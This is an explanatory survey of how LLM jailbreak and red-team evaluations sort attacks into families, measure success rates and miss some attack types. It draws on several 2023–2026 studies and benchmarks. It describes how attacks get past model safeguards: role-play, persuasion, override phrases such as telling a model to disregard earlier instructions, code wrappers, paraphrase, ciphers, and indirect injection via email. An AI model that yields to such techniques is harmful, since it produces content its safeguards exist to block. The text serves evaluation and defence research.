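# Which attack families LLM jailbreak and red-team evaluations test, and which they miss

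## What does it mean for a jailbreak evaluation to cover an attack family?

A jailbreak evaluation tests whether people can get around the safeguards of a large language model (LLM). Testers write or generate inputs meant to draw out answers the model would normally refuse to give, and count how often those inputs succeed. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, by hand or by machine, to find its failures.

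An evaluation's results depend on which attacks the testers tried, and nobody can try them all. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found 2,521 distinct attacks and attack-finding methods in 932 research papers. Testers therefore group attacks into families by the mechanism they use to get past safeguards. Asking the model to play a character with no rules belongs to one family, and writing the request in a cipher belongs to another. But testers can mean quite different things when they say they covered a family.

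### How a model comes to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to produce text. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, they give the model example requests with the answers they want and adjust it until it imitates those answers. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. It doesn't take many of these. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of harmful prompts safely.

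The model may not learn the rule its developer intended. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that it learns "refusal triggers", wording that accompanied refusals in training. Some of these triggers are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them. The paper is about this over-refusal, but the same account would help explain jailbreaks, since a harmful request without the familiar wording is less likely to be refused.

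*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a related weakness in models trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. Such models are brittle when the intent is obscure. OpenAI's shorter public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, explains that GPT-5's training instead judges the answer, penalising answers that break the safety policy and rewarding safe answers for being helpful. This should make disguising a request less useful, but the comparison in that account tests questions with both innocent and harmful uses rather than deliberate jailbreaks.

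Training is only one layer of defense. Anthropic also protects its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the product, so testers have to say which they attacked.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output that its safeguards would normally block. Prompt injection means inserting instructions into a model's input to override those of its user or operator. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in outside data, such as a web page, a file or a software tool's output.

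Asking a chatbot for weapon-making instructions and presenting the request as research for a film is a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, an assistant that handles email might open a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and obey it. The failure is that the assistant followed an order from the wrong source, since forwarding email is an ordinary task that no safety training forbids. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the problem to the technology itself, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

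Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct vulnerabilities that people often conflate. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a jailbreak as a prompt injection that aims to evade a safety policy. Under either definition, the two need different tests, because testing a model on a list of forbidden requests doesn't measure whether an email assistant follows instructions in strangers' emails.

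### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with seed prompts, the plain harmful requests that testers will apply an attack to. These have to be requests that models usually refuse, because if a model answers the plain version, the test can't show whether the attack works. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, used 1,200 seeds across twelve categories of risk for the text part of its version 0.5 jailbreak benchmark.

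In *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an attack is a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt P into a jailbreak prompt T(P). The model M returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then compares R with P to decide whether the response fulfills the original request. The judge does not see T(P), because the transformation may have made the request unrecognizable.

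*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole chain, from seed request to judge. The study used 50 seeds from a public list, including a request for a letter to someone's employer full of false accusations. One attack translated each seed into four languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent the translations to three openly available models, and translated the answers back into English. One judge counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, which gave a success rate of 96.0%. Another judge, a language model instructed to check for refusal and then score how specific and convincing the answer was, gave a rate of 2.7%.

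The gap is at least partly due to responses that contain neither a refusal nor the requested letter. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The percentage in question is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attacked responses that the judge counts as violating ÷ all attacked responses judged

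Many studies calculate the success rate over requests instead of responses. They try the attack several times on each request and count a success if any try works, which can raise the rate a great deal. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try reaches about 60% when the same attack gets 90 tries.

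A success rate also needs a baseline, because some models answer some seeds with no attack at all. The resilience gap supplies one:

Resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain seeds − safe-response rate on the same seeds under attack

Under the stricter judge, Vicuna answered 24% of the plain requests harmfully, so its safe-response rate was 76%. When the testers put twenty examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before each request, the safe-response rate fell to 56%. The attack success rate is therefore 44%, but the resilience gap, which is the drop in the safe-response rate, is only 20 percentage points because Vicuna already had a 24% failure rate without the attack.

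### What someone asks for and how they ask for it

Every attacked prompt has a hazard category, the kind of harm requested, and an attack family, the way the request gets its disguise. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) was already treating these as independent dimensions when jailbreak research was young: one technique can serve many harmful ends, and one end is reachable by many techniques. The independence matters for coverage because a test can be complete along one dimension and nearly empty along the other. Here is an imaginary test of 400 prompts:

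| Hazard category | Role-play | Encoding | Persuasion | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark's builders could truthfully advertise coverage of all four hazard categories. But if a developer had trained a model heavily to resist role-play attacks, the model might score close to zero on this benchmark while failing most of the time against ciphers, and the result would not show that weakness. According to Maple and colleagues, widely publicised role-play templates also tend to dominate real, informal attack collections, leaving less visible techniques underrepresented.

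"Coverage" can refer to either dimension. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), it means the share of safety policies that the attacks breached more than 10% of the time, which was between 64.3% and 78.6% for a group of target models. This measure covers the rows of the grid, and a lower number means the model held up better.

Attack generation methods, the procedures for finding attacks, are also easy to mistake for families. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Iyer and colleagues classify GCG itself as a generation method, but they classify the strings it produces as obfuscation, along with other ways of getting past input filters. A benchmark could run five search programs and still test only one family if all five produce the same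 kind of string.

### What the attacker can know and do

Testers also have to choose a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer can. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to compute which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Most of the attacks Xu and colleagues tabulate need only black-box access.

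Attacks also differ in how they are carried out. A single-turn attack fits in one message, while a multi-turn attack works through a conversation, for instance by starting innocently and escalating. An attack can be fixed, or it can adapt to the target's defences and earlier answers, in which case even a refusal gives the attacker useful information. It can also use text, images, sound or other media.

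These choices limit which attack families an evaluation can cover before anyone selects an attack. A test that allows only one message cannot include gradual escalation, for example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with this limit, which tests only single text prompts from black-box attackers. The earlier methodology behind it also excludes attacks that work by switching language, such as the translation attack above. Leaving families out is legitimate, and Maple and colleagues list their exclusions openly, but a good score is not evidence of how well a model resists the missing families.

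The number of attempts matters as much as access, because repeating a plain request can produce harmful answers that a single try misses. When Llama 2 was asked each of the 50 plain requests once, it gave no answer that the stricter judge counted as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues then sent every request 100 times, undisguised and at a common default setting for randomness, and the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The 50% is rough because some of the 100-try responses were incoherent or off the subject, and nobody had checked this judge's accuracy against human labels.

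### Presence, share and effort

In the weakest sense, an evaluation covers an attack family if it includes at least one attack from that family. Iyer and colleagues audited public benchmarks by this standard. They sorted attacks into a grid of 24 cells, by the attacker's target and the kind of defence the attack gets round, and found that three major benchmarks together reached at most six cells, or 25%. Weighting each cell by the number of attack types it contains raises the figure to about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells where researchers have catalogued the most attacks. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower number because, they argue, weighting confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. Neither number reflects how many tests a benchmark devotes to a cell, since a single prompt is enough for the cell to count as covered.

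Coverage as share is the fraction of the tests that each family gets. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the text in ciphers. The other nine use methods such as role-play, prompt injection and nonsense strings. The set includes several families, but ciphers make up about two thirds of it, so an unweighted average over all 28 would mostly measure how a model handles ciphers.

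It is harder for readers to tell how much effort an evaluation put into each attack. Nguyen and colleagues at first gave one try per request to DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction, and up to 25 tries to an attack that keeps rewriting the request. Against Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points. They then allowed both attacks at most five tries and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, and DeepInception led by 50 points. Because the number of tries and the number of searches changed together, the experiment can't show how much each mattered. But both comparisons included the same two families, and a reader who knew only that would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two results about which family is the greater concern.

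Some testers measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

### Representative of what?

To give each attack family its proper share of a benchmark, the builder needs a reference population of attacks to compare against. At least three populations could serve.

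Attacks are easiest to count in papers. GCG alone appears in 376 of the 932 papers that Iyer and colleagues sampled. But researchers publish attacks that are new or convenient to study, and these may not be the ones people use against chatbots.

The attacks that people attempt look different. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51.0% of the adversarial dialogues. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any family, at 9.4%. A challenge with set tasks only approximates ordinary misuse, but it does record which attacks people choose when they try to break a model.

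Developers worry most about the attacks a determined adversary could find with skill, money and time. No one can list these, since many of them don't exist yet. The nearest thing to a sample comes from people with good reason to look hard. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which takes reports of flaws from outsiders, and from government AI safety institutes. Experienced red-teamers found them by attacking deployed safeguards. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives the full score for discoverability to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work to find. A benchmark built only from public techniques leaves out the second kind.

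"Representative" and "under-sampled" have meaning only relative to a chosen reference, such as one of these populations. Encoding attacks did worst in the challenge but fill two thirds of the set that came mostly from experts. These findings don't conflict, because the models and purposes differed, but a benchmark builder would include few encoding attacks based on the first and many based on the second. A test that is half role-play would match the challenge fairly well but badly under-sample ciphers compared with the expert set. Possible damage is another reference, and it can outweigh frequency. A rarely used technique may still deserve a large share of the tests if it works on requests for biological weapons.

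## How are attacks sorted into families, and does the scheme matter?

Schemes that sort attacks by mechanism differ in the number of mechanisms they include and the boundaries between them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced an early and influential scheme based on two proposed reasons why safety training fails.

### Two reasons why safeguards fail

One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeing phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and text that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal. On GPT-4, prefix injection drew on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests,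 but only 6% when the researchers replaced the agreeing phrase with a plain greeting.

The other reason is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learned to read and write from, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests in Base64. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of them. Of its responses, 91% were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. A model can therefore become easier to attack in this way as it becomes more capable.

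Sorting attacks by mechanism helped show that a model can resist one family and still be vulnerable to others. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the study's 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But for each request, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on Claude.

These percentages describe models from 2023, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both causes. The causes remain a hypothesis, since Wei and colleagues could not see inside the commercial models and could confirm them only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the specific reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood, and tries to refine the account by looking at which domains of language a model's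 training covered.

Two causes are also not enough to sort attacks, because each covers a huge range of them and one prompt can exploit both. Someone building a benchmark needs smaller groups and a rule for deciding where each prompt goes.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons built a taxonomy of attacks before its version 1.0 jailbreak benchmark. In its announcement, MLCommons (2026) complained that organisations were testing different, unstated sets of attacks, which made results hard to reproduce and claims of coverage hard to defend. Version 0.7 of the taxonomy has four families, which divide into eight categories and then seventeen leaves, the smallest groups. Maple and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in their February 2026 methodology paper.

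| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | Plain edits, made by hand; transfer perturbations, designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | Hides or repackages the request | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas, such as a structured data format |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to behave differently | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
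| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of the prompt to mislead | Innocent framing around a harmful core; assembly from fragments |

Maple and colleagues wanted a taxonomy that testers could use to build a benchmark, and they set six requirements for it:

- It covers only attacks that fit in a single prompt.
- Its top level sorts by mechanism, rather than by type of harm or part of the system.
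- Each prompt belongs in exactly one leaf.
- Each branching point uses a single criterion.
- Every category has concrete prompts that testers can run.
- Together, the categories span the major known ways of getting past safeguards.

They then compared eight earlier schemes against this list. None met more than three of the requirements, while their own scheme met all six. This gap is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for their own purpose and the other schemes were built for different ones. But it explains why they didn't simply adopt an existing taxonomy.

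Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge and then tried to place real attacks in it. They took the attacks from research papers, public code collections and practitioners' lists, covering 2015 to 2025. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they tightened the definitions or, if that failed, changed the branches, and then placed every attack again. They stopped when every attack fitted exactly one leaf and no branch needed changing. Although the tree fits the attacks they used to adjust it, other people may still find it hard to apply to new ones.

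The published tree also gives each mechanism a prevalence value, which measures how well represented it is in that collection, not how often people use it.

One branch of the scheme fits poorly with its stated rules. Maple and colleagues intend an attack's family to depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt. But they separate plain perturbations from transfer perturbations largely by how the attacker produced them, which is supposed to be a separate matter from family. Plain perturbations are made by hand for one prompt, while transfer perturbations are made through automated rewriting and sustained probing for reuse on many. A person and a program could produce the same paraphrase, and a tester looking only at the text couldn't tell which category it belonged to.

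### A grid built from 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues started from the literature and covered far more than single prompts. They took 932 papers from a security database run by the company Promptfoo and had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack that works on a finished model, leaving out attacks on training. It found 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct groups. After discarding 161 groups that were not attacks or were out of scope, they sorted the rest into a tree with 507 leaves, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for finding attacks. Groups from the papers filled only 401 leaves, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about what an attacker could do.

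The same leaves also fill the 24-cell grid behind the benchmark audit, which has four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets:

- safety and alignment bypass, where the model produces harmful output
- system and tool hijacking, where it takes an unauthorised action
- information exfiltration, where it gives away private data
- service disruption, where it becomes slow, costly or useless

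The top two categories differ in whether an attack gets the model to write malicious code, which is a safety bypass, or to run it, which is hijacking.

Each column is a technique, matched to the defence it gets around. Instructional attacks get around the model's ranking of whose instructions count most. Persuasion and deception get around its alignment training, and obfuscation gets around input filters. Cross-modal attacks exploit safeguards that cover only text, while indirect injection exploits a failure to separate trusted instructions from outside data. The last column, model internals, covers attacks on the model's architecture or internal representations.

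The language model did about 95% of the sorting, so Iyer and colleagues had two experts check a sample of 200 of its labels. The reported accuracy was 92.0%, and most of the 16 errors put an attack on the right branch but in the wrong leaf. That figure depends on how strict the checker is. One expert accepted 92% of the labels, and the other accepted 72% because they insisted on the most specific leaf available.

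Agreement between people is a harder test. On 115 items, the experts' chosen labels fell in the same cell of the grid 86.1% of the time and in the same leaf 70.4% of the time. Iyer and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for leaves. Its correction for chance agreement barely changes the leaf figure, because two people choosing among 507 leaves would almost never agree by chance. Both experts were responding to a label the language model had already chosen, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had seen no label first.

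A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the same 200 attacks using the same instructions. It chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5% of the attacks, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. The two models disagreed most often about whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation. Counts by row therefore look fairly reliable, but counts for individual leaves are more doubtful.

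The data behind the grid is also incomplete. In 13 papers that an expert read, the extraction caught 76 of 85 attacks and missed lesser-known ones. Iyer and colleagues also looked for 26 relevant attack papers cited by another survey and found only 8 in their collection. The techniques from the other 18 still appeared in the taxonomy, through other papers that cited them. The collection therefore seems to cover known techniques better than it covers the papers themselves.

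### Twenty-nine names for one attack

Merging mentions of the same attack was hard because researchers don't use consistent names. GCG, a gradient search, goes by 29 names in the 376 papers that mention it. AutoDAN, another automated method for finding jailbreaks, has 11 names across 259 papers.

Counting names greatly overstates the number of attacks the field has discovered, because one technique can have several names. A search for one name will miss papers that use another, and a reader can't always tell from two titles whether they concern the same technique. Iyer and colleagues therefore grouped equivalent names by hand into more than 50 clusters. They also needed rules to avoid merging too much, for example to keep GCG separate from the broad label "gradient-based" and to keep different techniques apart when they share a name.

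Even after this work, the number of attacks depends on how finely one divides them. The leaf for GCG holds 67 attack groups, many of them variations on the original search. Sixty leaves in the taxonomy are catch-alls of this kind, each holding at least ten distinct techniques. Treating the 67 as one makes sense when measuring how much research goes into gradient search, but a developer who wants to know whether a defence against the original also stops its variants needs to distinguish them.

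### Two prompts in three schemes

The schemes agree on simple cases, such as a harmful request followed by a seemingly nonsensical string found by gradient search. They disagree on others, such as a prompt that asks the model to play a character with no rules and gives that character a request written in Base64.

| Scheme | Suffix found by gradient search | Role-play with an encoded request |
|---|---|---|
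| Two causes | Arguably either | Both |
| MLCommons 0.7 | Perturbation, as an adversarial trigger | Overt carriers or encoding abuse, whichever dominates; left out if neither does |
| Target and technique grid | Safety bypass by obfuscation; the search method has a separate entry | Safety bypass, by persuasion or by obfuscation |

The suffix's appearance isn't enough to establish why it works. It fits mismatched generalization because a string of nonsense looks nothing like ordinary safety training data. But if it works by making the model more likely to start by agreeing, it resembles prefix injection and belongs with competing objectives.

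Maple and colleagues classify suffixes found by search as perturbation, alongside paraphrases and deliberate misspellings, while Iyer and colleagues classify them as obfuscation, alongside ciphers. The two teams' figures for how common "encoding" or "obfuscation" attacks are would therefore not be comparable. The MLCommons tree puts swapping a sensitive word for a synonym and writing the request in Base64 in separate families, while *Jailbroken* treats both as obfuscation.

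The role-play prompt is harder to classify because it uses two techniques. In the MLCommons scheme, a tester has to decide which one dominates. The tester could remove each in turn and see whether the attack still works, but the answer could change with the model. In the 2023 experiments, the popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Base64 worked on 3%. With Claude v1.3, the figures were 0% and 38%. The same combined prompt might therefore count as role-play on one model and as encoding on the other. A label that stays the same across models has to be based on the prompt's text, and two careful people could reasonably label the same text differently.

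### What a one-leaf rule hides

There are still good reasons to give each prompt only one label. No prompt counts twice, so the shares of all the labels add up to 100%, and a benchmark's builders can compare this year's mix of attacks with last year's. If prompts could have several labels, builders could claim more coverage from the same prompts.

Sorting each prompt by its dominant technique hides combinations. Suppose a test contains 40 prompts that use only role-play, 30 that use only encoding and 30 that use both. The testers will report 70 role-play prompts and 30 encoding prompts if they decide that role-play dominates in the mixed prompts, or 40 and 60 if they decide that encoding does. In either case, readers can't tell that 30 of the 100 prompts combine the two.

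Filing mixed prompts under one family can also distort success rates. If role-play alone works on 4 of 40 prompts (10%) and the combination works on 18 of 30 (60%), filing them all under role-play gives that category a success rate of 22 ÷ 70, or about 31%. A developer might then spend months training the model against role-play, when 18 of the 22 successes came from mixing it with something else.

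Combining techniques can produce a much stronger attack than any of them alone. Wei and colleagues combined prefix injection, Base64 and a third technique that forbids the usual words of refusal. On Claude v1.3, the three techniques alone worked on 0, 12 and 5 of the 32 requests, which is at most 17 different requests. The combination worked on 21, so it succeeded on at least four requests where every technique had failed alone. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result matches the prediction in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that techniques a model resists singly may, when combined, take a prompt beyond what safety training covered.

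Neither of the detailed schemes handles attacks that combine mechanisms well. Maple and colleagues exclude prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism and reserve them for future versions. Iyer and colleagues give hybrid attacks one of their 316 lowest-level jailbreaking categories. Their grid also has an empty cell for attacks that use indirect injection to bypass safety training, where instructions hidden in outside data lead the model to produce harmful content. They report that people have demonstrated such attacks, typically by putting a persuasive or disguised request inside the injected text. The cell is empty because these attacks defeat two defences at once and the grid allows for only one.

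A benchmark could keep the single leaf for its totals and also record every technique that each prompt uses. This would take more labelling work, but it would keep the totals comparable over time and show how combinations of techniques performed.

### How the scheme changes the result

Whether testers report results by family or by category matters as much as which scheme they choose. In the October 2026 results from Maple and colleagues, the overt-carrier family includes role-play and template attacks, which drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and direct overrides, which did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The encoding-abuse family includes wrappers and schemas, at 32.8%, and encoding tricks, also between 12.0% and 14.9%. Averaging the two categories in each family would give between 22% and 26% for both families, making them look about equally dangerous and hiding the large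 differences within them. The exact rates are rough, because the benchmark's automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses when tested against human labels, and its errors may vary by type of attack.

Claims about coverage depend even more on the scheme. That benchmark includes at least one attack from each of the eight MLCommons categories, so its coverage is complete at that level, although the published results omit one category because of a problem with the judge. But its twelve attacks cover at most twelve of the seventeen leaves, or 71%, because each attack can occupy only one leaf.

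On the grid from Iyer and colleagues, the same benchmark would cover at most three of 24 cells, or 12.5%. It tests only for harmful output, which confines it to one row, and it excludes images, outside data and access to the model's internals, which leaves three columns. Those deliberate exclusions account for much of the drop. But a buyer who sees one benchmark advertised with full coverage and another with 25% can't tell which is broader until someone has placed both on the same scheme.

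## How do attacks contained in a single prompt work, and how often do they succeed?

Four studies have each run many single-prompt attacks on several models. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the oldest models, and Xu and colleagues included some from 2025. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included newer commercial models. Maple and colleagues published the most recent results in October 2026, for version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark.

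| Study | Harmful requests | Attacks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 160 | 17 | Nine, from 2023 and 2024 |
| Xu and colleagues | From HarmBench, a public benchmark | 13 | Ten, from 2023 to 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | 100 | 20 | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Maple and colleagues | 264 | 12 | Eight, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 |

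The same attack can have different success rates in different studies, so comparisons within one study are safer. DrAttack, which breaks a request into pieces and swaps in harmless-looking synonyms, succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 74% of the time in the test by Chu and colleagues and 49.5% of the time in the one by Xu and colleagues. But DeepSeek-V3 answered 49% of the questions in Chu and colleagues' test with no attack, so the 74% rate overstates the attack's effect.

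### What the MLCommons benchmark measured

Maple and colleagues wanted seed prompts that most models refuse but that can still draw out a harmful answer. They ran about 12,000 public prompts through twelve models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. In each of eleven hazard categories, they then took the 75 prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked the 24 clearest, which gave 264 seeds in total.

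The benchmark also uses a fixed rule to choose models. It takes the most downloaded open-weight chat models (those whose parameters anyone can download), with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Two of the ten chosen models became unavailable, leaving three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. The benchmark excludes closed commercial models for now, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing.

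For each attack, the testers tried several settings on about 15 other requests and kept the settings that worked best. They still could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They attribute this partly to papers defining success differently and partly to newer models resisting old attacks.

Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain seeds to 18.65% under attack. Nearly all of the rise came from some of the attack categories:

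| Category | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| No attack | 11.08% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both perturbation categories | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Role-play added almost 25 percentage points to the rate for plain requests, while the four categories in the last row added only about one to four.

The published results omit one of the twelve attacks because the MLCommons judge could not handle it. The other eleven are spread over seven categories, so at least three categories must contain only one attack. A single attack can change how a category ranks. Hong and colleagues found that, on commercial models, attacks that transform the text led the other groups by 2.3 points, but trailed by 1.7 points when CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as coding problems, was excluded. The MLCommons judge also makes many errors,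 so its rates are approximate.

### Role-play and fictional framing

A role-play attack leaves the request mostly unchanged but asks the model to answer as someone else. The attacker describes a character who would answer anything, or a story in which the harmful text would naturally come next. This exploits the conflict between following instructions and staying safe, because the model has learned to stay in character when a user asks for a story, and a refusal would break the fiction.

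The best-known role-play attacks are fixed templates that people copy, so a developer can train a model to recognise them or filter them out. Freshly written scenarios are harder to catch. In one attack that Hong and colleagues tested, a helper model writes a new role description for each request. Against the small model Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 27% of the time with one helper and 61% with another. The best helper was Vicuna, an old and fairly weak model that never refused to write the descriptions. The success rate of a role-play attack can therefore depend as much on the helper model as on the target.

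Role-play still works on some recent models, as the 35.7% in the MLCommons results suggests. GPT-5.2 resisted most fixed transformations of a request almost completely, but GPTFuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters human-written templates, succeeded against it 41.8% of the time.

### Persuasion

Persuasion attacks give the model a reason to answer. The attacker might claim professional authority, appeal to emotion, or argue that the information will prevent harm. Whether a model should answer often depends on why someone is asking, and the model usually can't verify the reason given.

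Persuasive prompts are ordinary prose, so a filter for strange characters or well-known templates has little to detect. Xu and colleagues tested several defences on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Reminding the model of its safety rules cut the persuasion attack's successes by 94% on Llama but only 1% on Mistral. A classifier that screens prompts cut them by about a third on each model. A detector that uses the model's internal activity stopped all of them, but running it requires access to the model's internals.

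Success varied widely even among models of a similar age:

| Model | Persuasion | Code wrapper | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5% | 49.5% | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | 10.0% | 33.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.5% | 28.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, was slightly easier to persuade than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models are not always more resistant. Resistance seems to depend a lot on how the developer trained the model.

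The MLCommons results add no newer evidence on this, because Maple and colleagues had to leave out the benchmark's only attack in the category closest to persuasion. Attacks in that category give a harmful request an innocent or deceptive framing.

### Direct override

In an override attack, the attacker openly tells the model that its rules no longer apply, for example by telling it to disregard earlier instructions or by announcing a special mode without restrictions. The attack targets how the model prioritizes instructions. The developer's rules and the user's message both reach the model as text, so the model has to learn from training that the developer's rules outrank the user's message.

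Instruction overrides are probably the easiest family to defend against, because the attacker has to say what they are doing. A developer can train the model to give its own rules priority, or filter for the characteristic wording. Chu and colleagues tested two popular "developer mode" prompts, which mix an override with a persona. Both worked on about 90% of questions with Vicuna and on 2% or fewer with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. On GPT-4, one succeeded 8% of the time and the other 51%, although they use much the same idea. Small differences in wording can matter a lot, so a test of one override is weak evidence about the others.

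In the MLCommons results, overrides succeeded only slightly more often than plain requests. One possible reason is that developers have had years to train models against the best-known overrides.

### Structured wrappers

A wrapper turns the request into a different kind of task, such as completing a computer program, filling in a table or producing a data file, with the harmful answer as part of the output. Safety training consists largely of ordinary questions and answers, so refusal may not carry over to these formats. The model has also learned to complete half-finished structures like the ones in these prompts.

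Wrappers use few tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and their success rates are fairly consistent. The code wrapper that Xu and colleagues tested used fewer than 900 tokens per attack on Llama 3, the fewest of the 13 attacks in the study. Its success rate averaged about 55% across the ten models tested. It did much better than persuasion on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the most resistant models.

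The ReNeLLM attack combines rewording with a wrapper. It rewrites the request, then places it inside a task such as completing code. It succeeded 79.5% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% with o1-mini, the highest rate of any attack on each model, but never with Qwen2.5-Max. Two models with similar average scores can evidently have quite different weaknesses.

The prompt-screening classifier removed more than 90% of the code wrapper's successes on both small models. It removed 59% of ReNeLLM's successes on Mistral and 27% on Llama, so screening for code-like prompts is not enough when the attacker also changes the request. Checking the finished answer should be more reliable, since putting a dangerous instruction in a table doesn't make it safe.

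### Character edits and paraphrase

Some attacks change the wording or spelling of a request but keep its meaning. Character-level attacks misspell words, insert spaces or shuffle letters. Paraphrase attacks replace whole words or phrases, for instance by asking about a crime in the past tense as though it were history. Both exploit safeguards that depend on familiar wording, whether these are lists of banned words or refusals the model learned.

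Character edits work poorly against a model that can still recognise the request. The character-level attack in the study by Xu and colleagues succeeded 18% of the time on average, but less than 5% of the time on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack tries random edits until one works, so even these low rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets.

A good paraphrase is harder for a filter to catch because it reads like a normal question. When Chu and colleagues ran eight defences together, DrAttack kept the highest success rate of any attack, falling from 63% to 36%. In later tests by Xu and colleagues on newer models without added defences, DrAttack succeeded no more than 3% of the time on the same three models that resisted character edits, but it reached 49% on Qwen2.5-Max.

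### Encoding, ciphers and the capability threshold

Encoding attacks rely on mismatched generalization. The attacker writes the request in a form that safety training may not have covered, such as Base64, a cipher, reversed text or a language rare in the training data.

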